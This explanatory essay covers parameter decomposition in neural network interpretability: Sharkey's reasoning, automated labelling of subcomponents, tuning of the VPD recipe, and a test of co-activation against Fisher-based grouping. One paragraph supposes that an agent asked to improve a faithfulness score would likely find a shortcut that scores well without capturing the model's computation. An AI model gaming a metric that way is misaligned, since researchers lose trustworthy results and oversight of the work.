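The move from dictionaries to parameter decomposition came from people who knew dictionaries well. Filan (2025), in *Lee Sharkey on Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition*, introduces Sharkey as best known for his early work on sparse dictionaries. Before APD appeared, Sharkey commented on a post showing that autoencoder latents can be split into smaller parts. To the question of how to train something that would find those parts directly, he replied that the answer depended partly on a "mathematical specification of what you want", and that Apollo was working on a method he thought would achieve it.

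Sharkey explains the reasoning in *Untangling Neural Network Mechanisms*, an interview on The Cognitive Revolution. Suppose an image model's activations differ slightly between cats in two positions. A researcher who looks closely enough can find a direction for each position, even if the network treats all cats alike. In Sharkey's view, the variables a network uses are the ones its computations operate on, so researchers should identify the computations first. A larger set of activations wouldn't settle how many cat variables the network uses, because it would only reveal more distinctions in the data.

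Even so, Sharkey doesn't think definitions are enough. He agreed completely when the interviewer, Nathan Labenz, suggested that Goodfire's private funding would be a big advantage for scaling the work, compared with Apollo's reliance on philanthropy.

Others emphasize how much work there is to do. *Making sense of parameter space decomposition* points out that by 2025 language models were solving Olympiad mathematics problems, while researchers had only recently worked out how a small model from 2021 does addition. It concludes that understanding such models will require a way to "dramatically scale up the scientific method". On this view, parameter decomposition is appealing because it could find a network's mechanisms automatically. A better definition would be valuable largely because a computer can search for whatever satisfies it.

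Goodfire's *You and Your Research Agent* predicts that interpretability will soon have "scaling laws", which would let researchers predict how much understanding they would gain from additional compute, with AI agents doing much of the work. Parameter decomposition has no such law yet. Its developers have published full decompositions of only two language models, one trained on broad text and a smaller one trained on simple stories, and two are too few to show a trend. A scaling law would also need a score that reliably tracks understanding, and some existing scores don't.

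### Which steps could be automated

Bushnaq and colleagues used a language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, to label the 10,000 subcomponents that were active most often. For each subcomponent, they gave the model up to 30 passages where it was important, along with the tokens that most often appeared there or came next. The model returned a label of about eight words and a short explanation. Researchers could hardly have done this by hand for every subcomponent.

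The instructions to the labelling model also cover the possibility that a subcomponent's positive and negative activations may correspond to two distinct roles, the fault Sharkey had noticed. Once a person had described it, a model could check for it thousands of times. That doesn't show whether a model would have found the pattern unprompted or identified the need for a new penalty.

Tuning is another good candidate. The VPD paper's recipe for new models lists six settings to adjust and says that three usually need the most work: the strength of the importance penalty, the learning rate and the learning rate of the adversarial search. Some of the guidance is nearly mechanical, such as reducing the search's learning rate in proportion when increasing the number of search steps. An automated system could run such a procedure many times. Automated tuning might have helped Cao and colleagues,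 who used the same penalty coefficient and learning rates for three quite different models.

The recipe also shows how automated tuning could go wrong. One tempting score is how well the model works with only its important subcomponents switched on. Bushnaq and colleagues warn that a method trained directly on this measure can score almost perfectly without capturing any more of the model's computation. The made-up lookup table they use to justify their stricter test would also score well. An agent told to improve this score would probably find a similar shortcut, so automation makes it more important to define the target carefully.

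People still trace circuits mostly by hand. To see how their model handles pronouns and closing brackets, Bushnaq and colleagues followed the flow of information this way through small parts of it, and they hope to automate the process. Goodfire already sells a tool meant for such work. Its product page, *Build AI models the way you write software*, advertises an agent that plans and runs experiments on a customer's model. According to The Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico*, the product began as an internal tool and costs companies $1,000 per user per month. Neither page shows that agents contributed to VPD. The contributions statement credits each idea to a person, although such statements seldom mention software.

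### A test of how to group subcomponents

Grouping subcomponents is the least developed step of the method. *Functioning coactivation, not Fisher, recovers published residual-MLP mechanisms*, a Goodfire report by Mayner, compared ten ways of measuring whether two subcomponents belong together. The standard measure is co-activation, which is how often both are important on the same input. The main alternative, based on Fisher information, uses gradients to judge whether changes to the two subcomponents would affect the output in similar ways. Mayner predicted that the Fisher-based measure would do better, and fixed the rule for deciding before running the main comparison.

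The prediction failed badly. On 20 published decompositions of toy networks, the best version of co-activation scored 0.99, where 1 means perfect agreement with the known mechanisms and 0 means chance-level agreement. The Fisher measure scored −0.01. K-FAC, another gradient-based measure, averaged 0.25, although it scored 0.80 on the five decompositions made with VPD.

The task is easy for co-activation in toy networks because their input features occur independently. Subcomponents that serve the same function are therefore important on the same inputs, while those that serve different functions rarely are. Mayner also built artificial cases in which co-activation carried no information, and the Fisher measure scored 0.36 on them. This suggests the idea has some use, but not on the decompositions people have actually produced.

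The language model was a harder test. Mayner originally planned to separate the training and test texts by document, but the shuffled dataset didn't record which document each text came from. He therefore wrote a new plan before computing any test results, chose 1,024 groups using one set of texts, and ran the comparison on another. He measured how much the model's predictions changed when he kept only some of the groups. The predictions changed less with co-activation groups than with groups from K-FAC or a second gradient-based method.

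In one example, the model should predict "her" after "After lunch, the businesswoman returned to". The selected co-activation groups alone restored almost all of the model's score for that word, while the groups from the other two methods restored essentially none of it. Mayner found that removing the gradient-based groups disturbed unrelated text less, but also had much less effect on the behaviour they were supposed to control. Co-activation probably started with an advantage, because it uses the importance values that VPD had trained to predict the effects of removing pieces.

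Here a new definition of which subcomponents belong together did worse than a simple count, which is evidence that not every conceptual change helps. The report has one named author, so it isn't evidence that an automated researcher can do this work. But much of the work consists of steps an agent could follow, such as fixing the rules, running every measure and keeping the test data sealed. Another possible improvement, which needs no new theory, is to raise the threshold in VPD's clustering, which counts a subcomponent as active when its importance exceeds 0.01. On the toy networks, co-activation scored 0.76 with that threshold and 0.98 with a threshold of 0.1. The margin of error is wide, but trying the higher threshold on the language model would take little effort.
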